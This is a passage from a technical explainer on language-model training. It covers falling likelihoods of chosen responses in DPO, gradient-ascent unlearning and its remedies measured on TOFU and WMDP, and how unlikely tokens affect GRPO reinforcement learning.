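The table shows how much the log-likelihood of the chosen responses changed under different versions of the training.

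| Training | Gemma 2B IT | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |

Rare rejected responses probably did not start this failure, because both responses in each pair came from the model itself. The human-labelled pairs each contained a refusal and an answer that complied, and the responses came from many different models, so the rejected ones were probably less likely under the model being trained. Yet the chosen responses gained probability. The comparison is imperfect because the runs on human-labelled pairs used one-fifth of the learning rate, and their chosen responses were probably unlikely too, which left them more room to rise.

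The filtered version kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, or about 18 pairs. Refusal rates rose more than they did with the supervised term. Training on fewer pairs could explain why the model was damaged less, but not why it refused more often. Training on a random sample of the same size would have shown more clearly how much selecting by score contributed. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but keeping more made refusal rates fall again.

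The chosen responses still lost a lot of probability after filtering, even as the models refused more often. Much of that probability presumably went to other refusals. A fall in the chosen response's likelihood can therefore warn of harm but doesn't measure it, so developers also need to check what the model produces instead.

### Comparing the remedies

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces DPO's loss with the squared distance between the lead and a target:

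loss = (lead − 1/(2τ))²

The constant τ sets the target and is unrelated to the gate's threshold. Once the lead passes the target, the updates reverse, so IPO does not keep widening the gap. But IPO still controls only the gap, and both responses can become less likely before the gap reaches the target. In the Pythia experiment, IPO reduced the fall in chosen responses from 11.90 to 0.95 and the fall in unrelated ones from 27.55 to 7.82. In the refusal experiment, chosen responses fell further with IPO than with DPO, by 73.4 in Gemma and 65.9 in Llama. The choice of target may explain part of this disagreement, since the Pythia experiment used a target of 5 and Razin and colleagues used 50.

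Cal-DPO avoids this weakness by giving the chosen and rejected responses separate targets, so the model cannot reach both by making both responses less likely. It was the strongest of the ungated methods in the Pythia experiment. Adding the sequence-level gate raised its change in chosen responses from +1.03 to +1.51, a much smaller improvement than DPO gained from the gate.

An added supervised term trains the model to imitate the chosen response at the same time. If the term has weight λ, the chosen response becomes more likely when

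g₊ · g₋ < (1 + λ/w) × |g₊|²

In the earlier example, where g₊ · g₋ was 1.2 and |g₊|² was 1, any λ above 0.01 would make the chosen response more likely at the start of training. A λ above about 0.12 would also make the rejected response more likely, because the two gradients point in similar directions. As w shrinks, the term grows relative to DPO's own update, so it continues to raise the likelihood of the chosen response after that update has become small. Yuan and colleagues found that methods with such a term consistently raised the likelihood of chosen responses in Mistral 7B.

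Developers can also rebalance the two pushes. Yan and colleagues improved poem writing by giving the rejected response a smaller β than the chosen one. When they reduced it too far, performance stopped improving, and they suggest that training had begun to resemble ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Yuan and colleagues propose dividing each response's gradient by its norm. The two gradients then have equal size, so a small step on a single pair cannot make the chosen response less likely.

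Ren and Sutherland tested a remedy, fine-tuning on both responses before preference training. It worked less well in the Pythia experiment, where it reduced the fall in unrelated responses from 27.55 to 20.27 but made the result for chosen responses slightly worse, at −12.20.

On-policy pairs address the problem of rare responses, but they can also make the two responses more alike. This may explain why they helped in mathematics but failed in the refusal experiment. In mathematics, Yan and colleagues paired the best of eight attempts at each problem with the worst, and dropped problems where all the attempts were equally good or bad. Most of the refusal pairs, by contrast, contained two refusals.

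## Why does unlearning by gradient ascent damage the whole model?

Gradient ascent damages the whole model because it keeps lowering the probability of text the model has already forgotten, which changes parameters the model also uses for its other answers. The updates stay large because very unlikely outputs still produce full-sized gradients, even when no further change is needed. Methods that weaken these updates usually preserve more of the model's abilities, but much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge may remain recoverable.

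### Measuring what a model has forgotten

Unlearning starts with a trained model and a forget set, the part of the training data whose influence developers want to remove. The rest of the data is the retain set. Ideally, the unlearned model would behave like one trained only on the retain set, but retraining a large model from scratch usually costs too much.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark small enough to make that comparison. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, so no existing model could know about them. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). They also train a comparison model without the forget set.

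The benchmark has two main scores. Model utility combines results on questions about the remaining fictitious authors, real authors and general facts. Forget quality measures how closely the unlearned model resembles the comparison model on the forget set. It uses the following ratio for each question, with every probability adjusted for the answer's length:

truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of a reworded correct answer

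A statistical test then compares the two models' truth ratios and gives a p-value between 0 and 1. A low value means the models clearly differ. Zhang and colleagues treat a value above 0.05 as evidence of meaningful forgetting.

A model fails this test if it can still give the answers. It can also fail by producing nonsense, because the comparison model would still write a fluent guess.

### How gradient ascent fails

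Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Llama 2 7B forget 10 of the authors. Forget quality improved briefly and then dropped, while utility quickly fell to zero. The model's predictions moved far from the original model's, and its answers turned into gibberish. The researchers call this catastrophic collapse.

Penalizing changes to the model's predictions on retained data does not always prevent this damage. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) added a KL penalty for such changes, but Llama 2 7B's utility still fell from 0.63 to 0.54 when it had to forget 1% of the authors, and to zero at 5% and 10%. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) also found that forgetting 1% was fairly easy, but that gradient ascent quickly reduced utility when the model had to forget 5% or 10%.

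Larger forget sets also mean more training steps, which may explain much of this difference. Wang and colleagues made five passes through the forget set in batches of 16, which takes about 60 steps for the 200 questions in the 5% task and about 15 for the 40 in the 1% task. The worst damage in the 5% task occurred between steps 20 and 40, after the 1% run had ended.

Unlearning can also go wrong on the smaller 1% task if training continues. When Zhang and colleagues checked the model after every step, forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then fell sharply. Stopping early can help, but they found no reliable pattern in when to stop.

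### Two explanations for the collapse

Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the gradient's constant size. In a simple classifier, once the model gives an example's label almost no probability, the gradient for that label's weights is about equal to the input. It stays that size as the probability falls further, so each step moves the model by about the same distance. They prove that, for a two-class version with nearly unrelated examples, the model's distance from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps.

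Wang and colleagues instead attribute the damage to the inverse-probability factor. They write the gradient of a token's log-probability as ∇p / p and argue that the growing 1/p concentrates training on tokens the model has already forgotten. In their 5% run, the inverse probability passed 10¹⁷ at around step 30.

They measure the consequences with the gradient effect, or G-effect:

G-effect = gradient of the loss on some data · gradient of the unlearning objective

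The G-effect multiplied by the learning rate is roughly how much one training step reduces the loss on a given dataset. It should be negative on the forget set, because the aim is to increase the loss there, but a negative value on retained data means damage.

With gradient ascent, the G-effect on the forget set fell from about 0 to −350,000. It followed a similar course and reached a similar size on retained data, so the damage there was comparable to or greater than the forgetting. The forgetting could outweigh the damage only before about step 20. The effect was strongest in the layers near the input, which are thought to hold more general knowledge.

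The measured G-effect does not support the inverse-probability explanation if taken literally. For gradient ascent, the two gradients in the formula are equal and opposite on the forget set, so the G-effect there is minus the square of the gradient's norm. A value of −350,000 therefore implies a norm of about 590, which is large but far below 10¹⁷.

The softmax resolves the conflict by canceling the inverse-probability factor, 1/p. If a token has a probability of 10⁻¹⁷, 1/p is 10¹⁷, but the gradient of p with respect to the logits has a norm of about 10⁻¹⁷. Their product is about 1, the constant size that Zhang and colleagues describe. Both explanations therefore rest on the same gradient, but only the constant-size explanation gives its scale correctly.

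Individual tokens may also have been less unlikely than the figure of 10¹⁷ suggests. Wang and colleagues write it as the inverse probability of a whole text. A 40-token answer would reach that value if each token had a probability of 0.37.

The gradient grows considerably at first. If the model has memorised an answer and gives each token a probability of 0.99, each logit gradient has a norm of roughly 0.01. The norm rises to roughly 1 as the token becomes very unlikely. This hundredfold increase makes the G-effect on the forget set about 10,000 times as large, because the G-effect depends on the square of the norm. After that, the logit gradient hardly changes.

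Later in training, the G-effect returned towards zero in most layers but stayed large in the output layer. This also fits the constant-size explanation, because the output layer's gradient can remain large even if little of the signal reaches the earlier layers.

Gradient size cannot be the whole cause, though, because both research groups used AdamW, which largely cancels differences in overall scale. The gradient's persistence probably matters more. In ordinary training, gradients from different batches increasingly point in different directions as the model approaches a good solution, so many of them cancel. Gradient ascent has no solution to approach, so its updates can keep accumulating in the same direction.

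Gradient ascent can damage other answers that share words with the one being forgotten. For example, one answer says that Hina Ameen, a fictitious author, "was born in Karachi, Pakistan". Developers want the model to forget the place, but gradient ascent also makes "was born in" less likely, and the model needs that phrase for other authors. The squeezing effect may add to the problem by moving probability towards whichever token the model already favours, which could produce repetitive text.

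### Negative preference optimisation

To slow the collapse, Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimisation (NPO), which keeps only the rejected response from the DPO loss. If p is an answer's current probability and p₀ is its probability before unlearning, the loss is

loss = (2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)ᵝ)

The slope of this loss with respect to log p is the weight that NPO puts on the ordinary gradient-ascent update:

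gradient = w × ∇ log p, with w = 2pᵝ / (pᵝ + p₀ᵝ)

NPO's weight starts at 1, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. With β = 0.5, the weight drops to 0.15 when log p has fallen by 5, and to 0.013 when log p has fallen by 10. A smaller β makes the weight shrink more slowly, and as β approaches 0, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

If each step of gradient ascent lowers log p by 0.1, an NPO step lowers it by 0.1 × w. Once log p has fallen by a large amount u, the weight w is approximately 2e⁻ᵝᵘ, so each further unit of decline takes about eᵝ times as many steps as the one before. The table shows the total fall in log p when β = 1.

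| Steps | Gradient ascent | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 5.3 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 7.6 |

Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their two-class model, NPO's distance from the starting point grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, which is what they mean by exponentially slower divergence. NPO keeps moving away from the starting point, but more and more slowly.

The proof assumes plain gradient steps, but the language-model experiments used AdamW. If every gradient shrinks together, AdamW can eventually cancel the reduction, but it adjusts too slowly to do so in a short run. For example, if the gradient has a size of 1 for 15 steps and 0.01 for the next 45, the final update with Adam's default settings is only about 3% of the learning rate.

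On the TOFU tasks, NPO outperformed the gradient-ascent methods. When forgetting 5% of the authors, only NPO and its variants achieved a forget quality above 0.05. At 10%, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set exceeded 0.05 while preserving most of the model's utility. These comparisons used the epoch at which each method's forget quality was highest, and developers could not identify that epoch without a retrained model to compare against. With more weight on the retain set, the combined method also exceeded 0.05 when forgetting 50% and 90% of the authors, with utility above 0.55.

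Training on the retain set improved forget quality as well as utility, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this training preserves the structure of the answers while NPO removes the facts. That would make the model more like one that was never trained on the forget set and so would write a plausible sentence with the wrong details.

### How far an answer has fallen, or how unlikely it is

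NPO's weight depends on how far an answer's probability has fallen since unlearning began, not on how unlikely the answer currently is. This is easiest to see in Wang and colleagues' token-by-token version of NPO. They also propose weighted gradient ascent, which multiplies each token's gradient by pᵅ, a weight that depends only on the token's current probability p.

The table compares the weights for two tokens that both now have a probability of 0.01.

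| Probability before unlearning | Gradient ascent | Token-level NPO, β = 1 | Weighted gradient ascent, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Token-level NPO almost stops pushing against the token that used to be likely, but it pushes at full strength against the one that was always unlikely, even though the model had barely learned it. Weighted gradient ascent gives the two tokens equal weight. When α is 1, its gradient is p × ∇ log p, which is the Dynamic Fine-Tuning gradient with the sign reversed.

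In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues set α to 5 or 7. With α = 5, a token's weight is 0.59 when its probability is 0.9 and 0.03 when its probability is 0.5. Weighted gradient ascent therefore almost stops the updates while a token is still fairly likely, not just when it is very unlikely, and they describe it as a form of early stopping.

The table shows their results for Llama 2 7B on the 10% task, all with the KL penalty on retained data. Extraction strength is higher when the model needs less extra information to reproduce the original answers. It should be low for forgotten authors and high for retained ones.

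| Method | Extraction strength, forgotten | Extraction strength, retained | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| Token-level NPO | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

NPO kept much of the model's utility, but it removed the answers it was supposed to keep as thoroughly as the ones meant to be forgotten. Weighted gradient ascent was far more selective.

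Forget quality ranks the methods differently. Every method fell far short of 0.05 on this task, but NPO came closer than weighted gradient ascent. A method does better on extraction strength the more of the answer it removes, whereas forget quality measures how closely the resulting model resembles one that never saw the answer. A model can therefore do well on extraction strength and badly on forget quality if it gives the correct answer much less probability than a model that never saw it would.

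### Losses that fade with probability

*CE-U* (Yang, 2025) proposes cross-entropy unlearning. At each position, the method removes the unwanted token from the model's predictions, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and trains the model towards the result. The gradient on the logits is exactly that of the unlikelihood loss, so the method amounts to unlikelihood training on the forget set. This gradient shrinks as the unwanted token becomes unlikely.

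Cross-entropy unlearning avoided a collapse without retained data. Llama 2 7B's utility was 0.61 after forgetting 1% or 5% of the authors and 0.55 after forgetting 10%. However, forget quality passed 0.05 only on the 1% task, where it was 0.16. It was 0.002 at 5% and about 0.00000001 at 10%. A fading gradient also does not guarantee fluent text. After forgetting 5%, the model answered a question about Hina Ameen's birthplace by repeating "Honorable member".

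Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBURN*, use a self-calibrated weight that also depends on the current probability:

weight = β × pᵝ / (pᵝ + (1 − p)ᵝ)

With β = 2, a token's weight is close to 2 when the model predicts it with near certainty, 1 when its probability is 0.5, and 0.0002 when its probability is 0.01. The method needs no frozen copy of the original model, so its peak memory use was about a tenth lower than NPO's.

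They tested it on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, after unlearning on related text. The table shows the percentage of questions Zephyr 7B answered correctly in the biology section and in MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge. None of these methods used retained data.

| Method | Hazardous biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.7 | 58.1 |
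| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 25.3 |
| NPO | 62.7 | 56.9 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 24.6 | 23.3 |
| Self-calibrated weighting | 28.4 | 51.4 |

Both tests offer four choices, so random guessing would score about 25%. NPO preserved general knowledge but removed almost none of the targeted knowledge. Weighted gradient ascent did as much damage as ordinary gradient ascent, even though its weight also shrinks as tokens become unlikely.

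This failure shows that a fading weight is not sufficient, and one reason may be that it fades too slowly. With α = 0.1, for example, weighted gradient ascent still gives a weight of 0.63 to a token with a probability of 0.01. The results also depend on the task. When Yang and colleagues made Llama 3.2 3B forget the Harry Potter books, weighted gradient ascent and the self-calibrated method produced similar results. Both reduced a measure of remembered facts from 40.0 to just over 2, while general knowledge fell from 60.5 to 50.4 with weighted gradient ascent and to 52.2 with the self-calibrated method.

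Another experiment more directly compared weighting tokens by their current probability with weighting them by how far that probability has fallen since the start of training. Yang and colleagues unlearned the books using 132 short questions and answers, once with the self-calibrated weight, which uses 1 − p, and once with each token's original probability in place of 1 − p, as in token-level NPO. The measure of remembered facts was 0.7 with the self-calibrated weight and 21.2 with the NPO weight, while general knowledge was 59.1 and 60.2. The NPO weight fades sooner on memorised text. When β = 2 and a token's probability has fallen from 0.99 to 0.5, the NPO weight is 0.41 and the self-calibrated weight is 1.

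### Adding a counterweight

Smoothed gradient ascent leaves the loss on each forgotten answer unchanged but also trains on other answers. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) pairs each forgotten answer with several normal ones, such as similar answers about retained authors. A smoothing rate, r, controls the balance. When r is 0, the method is ordinary gradient ascent. A negative r trains the model to produce the normal answers and pushes harder against the forgotten one, while a positive r pushes against both.

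Their TOFU experiments used only the 1% task, where gradient ascent had not collapsed. The best setting raised forget quality from 0.05 to 0.40 for OPT 2.7B, with a small loss of utility, but only from 0.05 to 0.10 for Phi-1.5. For Llama 2 7B, no setting improved on gradient ascent's forget quality of 0.007, and utility rose at best from 0.60 to 0.61.

The normal answers may redirect the update, but they don't limit how far the probability of the forgotten answer can fall. These results therefore provide little evidence about whether smoothing would prevent the collapse seen in longer runs.

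### Choosing which tokens to forget

Probability alone does not identify the tokens that contain the unwanted facts. In one example from Wang and colleagues, token-level NPO gave small weights to parts of the name of a fictitious prize and a relatively large weight to the word "his".

In *Unlearning What Matters*, Wu and Zhou (2026) try to find the important tokens before unlearning. They hide the nouns in each question and measure how much the probability of each answer token changes. A large change suggests that the token depends on whom or what the question is about. They combine this score with the entropy of the model's prediction and train on only the highest-scoring 20% of tokens.

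On the 10% task, selecting tokens made gradient ascent more precise for Llama 2 7B. Extraction strength fell from 0.16 to 0.07 for forgotten authors and rose from 0.42 to 0.63 for retained ones, while utility rose from 0.51 to 0.57. Selection also improved weighted gradient ascent and NPO on these measures. Updating fewer tokens could help even if they are chosen at random, as random masking did in supervised fine-tuning, so updating a random 20% of tokens would be a useful baseline.

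In one study, ordinary gradient ascent left the model with a utility of 0.51, whereas Wang and colleagues measured zero on the same task with the same model. Both used a KL penalty on retained data. Collapse therefore depends heavily on the details of training, and the size of the forget set alone does not predict it.

In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to separate unwanted words, such as a birthplace, from general words. Ordinary NPO reduced utility from 0.76 to 0.11 on the 5% task, confirming that NPO can also do severe damage. When they applied NPO only to the unwanted words, utility still fell by 74%. The loss on the general words rose even though the model never trained against them, so training against shared words cannot be the only way the damage spreads.

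Training the model to keep predicting the general words slowed the decline in utility. Zhou and colleagues attribute some of the remaining damage to the way NPO raises other tokens' logits while lowering the target's. Their loss acts only on the target token's logit. If the other logits stay fixed, every other token gains probability in the same proportion, including the most likely one. In practice, this loss changed the model's predictions less than NPO did and preserved most of the model's utility, with similar forget quality.

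### Forgotten or only hidden?

A model can stop giving an answer without losing the information behind it. For example, researchers can train a model to replace the answers in the forget set with responses such as "I don't know". When Wang and colleagues tested this on the 1% task, the extraction strength of the original answers rose slightly, from 0.80 to 0.84.

Gradient-based unlearning may also suppress knowledge more than it removes it. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) tested this by adding steering vectors to unlearned models. A steering vector is a list of numbers that shifts the model's hidden states while it runs, without changing its parameters. The vectors came from text outside the forget set, yet they restored more than half of the lost performance on the English forget set, so much of the information must still have been in the model.

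Later fine-tuning can also restore forgotten material by accident. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that unlearned models tended to recover the material after training on harmless data that did not contain it. A model that had never learned the material should not recover it this way. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) similarly found that when networks had learned logical clauses and one was erased, training on unrelated clauses brought it back, mostly by reversing the weight changes that had erased it.

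Harsher updates do not seem to solve the problem. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models that had unlearned TOFU authors through gradient ascent, NPO or "I don't know" training all quickly regained the answers when trained on the forget set again. Any model can learn from the forget set, but a retrained model resisted this recovery better. Pushing an answer's probability extremely low offers limited protection, because the softmax gives that answer a full-sized gradient when training raises its probability again.

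In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), relearning restored much of the lost performance, but the models remained below their original level. The gap was widest when 30–50% of the material had been unlearned. Unlearning may have erased some knowledge, or it may have damaged abilities the models needed to use that knowledge.

It is unclear whether gentler methods leave more knowledge hidden in the model than gradient ascent does. They stop lowering an answer's probability once it is unlikely, which could leave more of the underlying knowledge intact. Wu and Zhou acknowledge that training on only a few tokens may leave recoverable traces, but they did not test relearning. Like gradient ascent, the reweighted losses measure only what the model is likely to output, so training can reduce them without erasing the information inside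 the model.

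## Do unlikely tokens destabilise reinforcement learning?

Unlikely tokens can destabilise reinforcement learning, mainly when a model keeps training on answers that no longer match its predictions. When the answers are newly generated, unlikely tokens account for most of the update and can interfere with what the model learns from likelier tokens, but training doesn't usually collapse. Unlikely tokens also help the model find new approaches, so restricting them too tightly can slow learning.

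### How GRPO works

Most of the relevant experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. For each question, the model samples a group of answers, often eight, and a scoring rule grades them. Each answer then receives an advantage:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose two of eight answers are correct and score 1, while the rest score 0. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. GRPO gives every token the advantage of its answer, so it penalises a correct step in a wrong answer along with the mistake.

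Sampling is slow, so developers usually make several updates with each batch of answers. The model changes after the first update, which makes the batch slightly off-policy. GRPO corrects for this with an importance ratio:

ratio = p / p_old

Here p is the token's current probability and p_old is its probability when the model sampled it. The token contributes

advantage × ratio × ∇ log p

to the update, unless ratio clipping removes it. With typical limits of 0.8 and 1.2, clipping drops a rewarded token once its ratio rises above 1.2, and a penalised token once its ratio falls below 0.8. Gradient clipping shrinks the update from a whole batch, whereas ratio clipping switches off individual tokens.

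Clipping does not apply when an update would move a token back towards its old probability. A penalised token that has become 50 times as likely (a ratio of 50) therefore stays in the update with 50 times its usual weight.

### How a few tokens dominate an update

Unlikely tokens can supply most of the gradient even though a model rarely samples them, because most sampled tokens have probabilities close to 1 and produce almost no gradient. Suppose an answer has 80 tokens with a probability of 0.999, 15 with 0.8 and 5 with 0.1. If we measure each token's contribution as 1 − p, where p is its probability, the first group adds up to 0.08, the second to 3 and the third to 4.5. The five least likely tokens supply 59% of the total, before any cancellation between tokens.

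Yang and colleagues tested the consequences of their bound on each token's gradient with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They divided the sampled tokens into four groups by probability, from below 0.25 to above 0.75, and recorded how one plain gradient step changed each token's probability. Training on only the lowest group closely reproduced the pattern of changes from training on all the tokens, but training on only the highest group did not. Tokens in the highest group changed more in probability when the model trained on the lowest group than when it trained on them directly.

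In *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?*, the gradient from tokens with probability below 0.2 had 409% of the full gradient's norm and pointed in a similar direction. The average angle between the main directions of the two gradients was 28°, compared with 43° for tokens with probability above 0.8.

As a result, the probabilities of likely tokens can move in the wrong direction. Training should make tokens in rewarded answers more probable, but Yang and colleagues found that this happened for slightly fewer than half of the rewarded tokens with probabilities above 0.75, which is about what chance would produce. The count does not measure how far each probability moved, and a fall from 0.999 to 0.998 would make little difference to the model's answers.

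### Two ways to restore the balance

Yang and colleagues proposed two remedies. Advantage reweighting multiplies each token's advantage by

α × p + (1 − α)

With α = 0.3, the setting for logic puzzles, a token with a probability of 0.01 keeps 70% of its weight and one with a probability of 0.99 keeps almost all of it. The change is modest, since the first token's logit gradient is about 99 times as large as the second's before reweighting and still about 70 times as large afterwards.

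Low-probability token isolation, or Lopti, splits each update in two. The model first trains on tokens with probabilities of up to 0.5, then on the rest. If the first step lowers the probability of a likely token that was rewarded, that token has a larger gradient in the second step, which can correct the error.

The main test used "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which some people always tell the truth and others always lie, and the model must work out who is who. For a 3-billion-parameter model, reweighting improved performance over GRPO by 35.9%, Lopti by 38.5% and the two together by 46.2%. The advantage was largest on puzzles with more people, where correct answers are rarer.

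Reversing the two steps of Lopti made the model worse than ordinary GRPO, and training collapsed after the fourth pass through the data. The reversed version made just as many updates, so the extra updates alone cannot explain Lopti's success. Leaving the likely tokens out of training altogether also did serious damage.

In mathematics, the gains were much smaller. The table shows average scores on mathematics benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter model.

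| Training problems | GRPO | Reweighting | Lopti |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from DeepScaleR | 39.0 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| 57,000 from Open-Reasoner-Zero | 39.8 | 41.1 | 40.7 |

All of these runs used the same random seed, so chance could explain part of these small differences. The remedies also needed tuning. On the puzzles, setting α below 0.2 or above 0.3 could make the model worse than ordinary GRPO.

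### What changes when a model reuses its samples

Reusing a batch affects the ratios of unlikely tokens most. Suppose an update raises a token's logit by 0.2 and leaves the others unchanged. If the token's probability was 0.001, its ratio becomes 1.22, which is outside the usual limits, compared with only 1.002 if its probability was 0.99. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* derives that the variance of the ratio is roughly proportional to (1 − p)², and its measurements came close to this.

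Clipping therefore removes more of the unlikely tokens as the number of updates per batch grows, until likely tokens dominate the update. The paper uses this reversal to explain conflicting results in the research. Yang and colleagues made two updates per batch and found that unlikely tokens needed less weight. Other researchers made 16 and succeeded by training only on high-entropy tokens, which are sampled where the model is uncertain and are often unlikely.

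The paper then compared both approaches with DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper limit on the ratio. The scores below are percentages.

| Task and model | Updates per batch | Less weight on unlikely tokens | High-entropy tokens only | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 33.4 | 35.4 | 38.7 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B | 16 | 26.5 | 35.0 | 36.0 |
| Number puzzles, Qwen2.5 3B | 2 | 65.8 | 70.6 | 73.3 |
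| Number puzzles, Qwen2.5 3B | 16 | 57.4 | 73.8 | 74.4 |
| Questions about tables, Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 68.9 | 64.3 | 68.4 |
| Questions about tables, Qwen2.5 7B | 16 | 66.6 | 61.8 | 65.8 |

The explanation fits the first two tasks but not the third. On the first two, giving unlikely tokens less weight worked much worse with 16 updates, while training on high-entropy tokens did not. Even with two updates, giving unlikely tokens less weight beat DAPO on only one of the three tasks. The comparison appears to have combined the two remedies, which Yang and colleagues advise against for mathematics.

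Reuse also brings back a form of the inverse-probability factor. Since the ratio is p/p_old,

ratio × ∇ log p = ∇p / p_old

The derivative of the softmax contains a factor of p, the token's current probability. This cancels the 1/p in the gradient of log p, but not the 1/p_old in the ratio p/p_old, where p_old is the token's probability when the model sampled it. If p_old was 0.0001 and p is now 0.01, the ratio is 100 and the token's logit gradient has a norm of at least 99. Clipping would drop this token's gradient if the answer was rewarded but keep it if the answer was penalised. *Key Factors* removed clipping altogether, and the norm of the whole gradient rose about 200-fold.

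*When to Stop Reusing* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the collapse that often follows heavy reuse to these inflated ratios. A large update against a penalised token lowers its ratio again, so each burst should correct itself, but the update can still disturb the model's other predictions.

The experiments trained six models on four kinds of task, including mathematics and online shopping. With reuse, the models learned faster at first and then deteriorated sharply. When the deterioration began, the weights of the output layer started to change much faster, while those of the other layers remained stable. This surge did not occur without reuse. The proposed explanation is that the output layer receives the logit gradient directly, whereas earlier layers receive a weakened version.

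One remedy is to monitor the gradient of the output layer and, if it jumps far above its recent level, discard the update and sample new answers. This made training up to 2.93 times as sample-efficient as using each batch once, with no loss of performance. The method works whatever causes the jump, so its success doesn't show that unlikely tokens are the cause.

### When two programs disagree about a probability

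Ratios can be wrong even before the first update. Developers usually sample answers with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. The programs round numbers differently, so they can give the same token different probabilities even with identical parameters. Researchers call this training–inference mismatch.

Unlikely tokens again have the least reliable ratios. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two programs on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The ratios varied widely for unlikely tokens, but the absolute differences in probability were much more stable.

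*LongCat-Next* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes how mismatch and unlikely tokens might reinforce each other. When the team trained a model to interpret images, the model's entropy and the mismatch rose together, and it began to produce garbled text. The team argues that unlikely tokens entered the training data, training made them more probable, and the model then sampled them more often. Long answers suffered most because the mismatch accumulated from token to token.

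The team responded by discarding answers with unusually high entropy for the batch and answers containing any token whose probability differed too much between the programs. The second filter uses the absolute difference, so it would seldom catch a very unlikely token. Probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001 differ by less than 0.01, even though the first is 100 times the second. If unlikely tokens start the cycle, the entropy filter is more likely to stop it.

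Qi and colleagues looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent collapse. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve at least some of the time, so stable training should eventually have reached 100% accuracy. With no restriction on how far tokens could move, the mismatch grew until training collapsed.

Training became stable when Qi and colleagues ignored any penalised token whose probability had fallen by at least 0.5 since sampling. This affected at most 0.5% of the updates. A limit of 0.8 was too loose to prevent collapse. Only a token that started with a probability of at least 0.5 can fall that far, so the harmful updates penalised tokens that had been likely when sampled. Qi and colleagues suggest that penalising such tokens too strongly damages the knowledge stored in the model.

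The restriction worked only when the starting probability came from the sampling program. It failed when the training program recomputed that probability, as it does in many developers' setups.

### Penalties on answers the model no longer gives

A penalty is more dangerous when the wrong answer comes from a fixed dataset, because training keeps penalising the answer however unlikely it becomes. In on-policy training, the model rarely generates an answer that has become unlikely, so training stops penalising it. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows that with a fixed dataset, the objective of REINFORCE, the simple method on which GRPO builds, is unbounded, like that of gradient ascent in unlearning.

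Their remedy reduces the penalty as an answer becomes less likely. A correct answer always has a weight of 1, while a wrong answer has

weight = the smaller of p/p_old and 1

where p and p_old are now the probabilities of the whole answer. A wrong answer that has fallen to a hundredth of its original probability therefore has a weight of 0.01. Like negative preference optimisation, the method still pushes at full strength against an answer that was extremely unlikely from the start.

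They tested the method by sampling 16 answers to each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems and training Llama 3 8B on this fixed set. Plain REINFORCE improved the model at first, but by the end most of the model's outputs had no recognisable final answer. PPO, from which GRPO takes ratio clipping, made little progress because most answers soon passed the clipping limits. With the tapered method, the model kept improving. Training only on correct answers was also stable but gave much lower accuracy, so penalising wrong answers was useful as long as the penalties faded.

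*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) reports a result that complicates the role of very unlikely tokens. Training used 1,024 updates per batch of answers, compared with about four in typical GRPO. Qwen2.5-Math 7B stopped improving early with the usual clipping limits, but with much looser limits of 0 and 5 it learned quickly and then collapsed.

Before each collapse, some penalised tokens had a ratio of current to old probability below 0.0001. The old probability cannot exceed 1, so their current probability was also below 0.0001. Tian and colleagues call these tokens triggers. They left different tokens out of the update to test whether the triggers caused the collapse.

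| Tokens removed from penalised answers | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Collapse |
| Triggers only | Collapse |
| Tokens after the first trigger, except other triggers | Stable |
| All tokens after the first trigger | Stable |
| The whole answer, if it contains a trigger | Stable |

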